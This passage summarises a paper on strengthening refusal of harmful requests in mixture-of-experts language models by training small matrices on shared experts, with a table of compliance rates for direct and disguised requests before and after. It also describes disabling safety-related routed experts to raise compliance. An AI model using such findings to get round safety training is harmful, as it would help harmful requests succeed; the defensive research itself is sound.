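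Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEAL* that a sparse model's safety behaviour can depend on which experts are active. Their defence therefore strengthens the shared experts, which many recent MoEs run on every token alongside the ones the router selects. It adds small matrices to the shared experts, amounting to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters, and trains the matrices on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The router and the other experts do not change.

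The table shows how often four models complied with harmful requests before and after this training. The capability score is the average of five ordinary benchmarks.

| Model | Total parameters | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 27.5% / 15.6% | 66.4% / 57.5% | 49.9 / 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16.4 billion | 61.3% / 8.5% | 70.1% / 46.8% | 43.9 / 43.4 |
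| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 20.7% / 2.4% | 53.6% / 33.8% | 61.5 / 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 5.8% / 1.1% | 31.9% / 24.0% | 69.6 / 69.2 |

The defence works well against direct requests and reduces capability only slightly, but disguised requests still succeed between a quarter and more than half of the time. Meng and colleagues tested no dense models, so these rates don't show whether sparse models are worse at refusing. Comparing released models would also be misleading, because differences in safety tuning could easily hide any effect of the architecture. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE are both sparse and of similar size, yet before the defence one complied with direct requests more than twice as often as the other.

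Some of the improvement may come from additional safety training of any kind. Meng and colleagues tested this by training about the same number of parameters in three of Qwen1.5-MoE's routed experts instead. Compliance with direct requests fell only from 27.5% to 22.2%, while a variant of their defence applied to the shared experts reduced it to 13.1%. At least in this model, safety training worked better on the shared experts, which every token uses.

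The approach has limits in models with small shared experts. Qwen3.5 has the smallest of the four models, and Meng and colleagues think most of its safety behaviour lies in the routed experts. When they disabled safety-related parts of those experts, the defended model complied with 13.2% of direct requests and the original with 5.9%.
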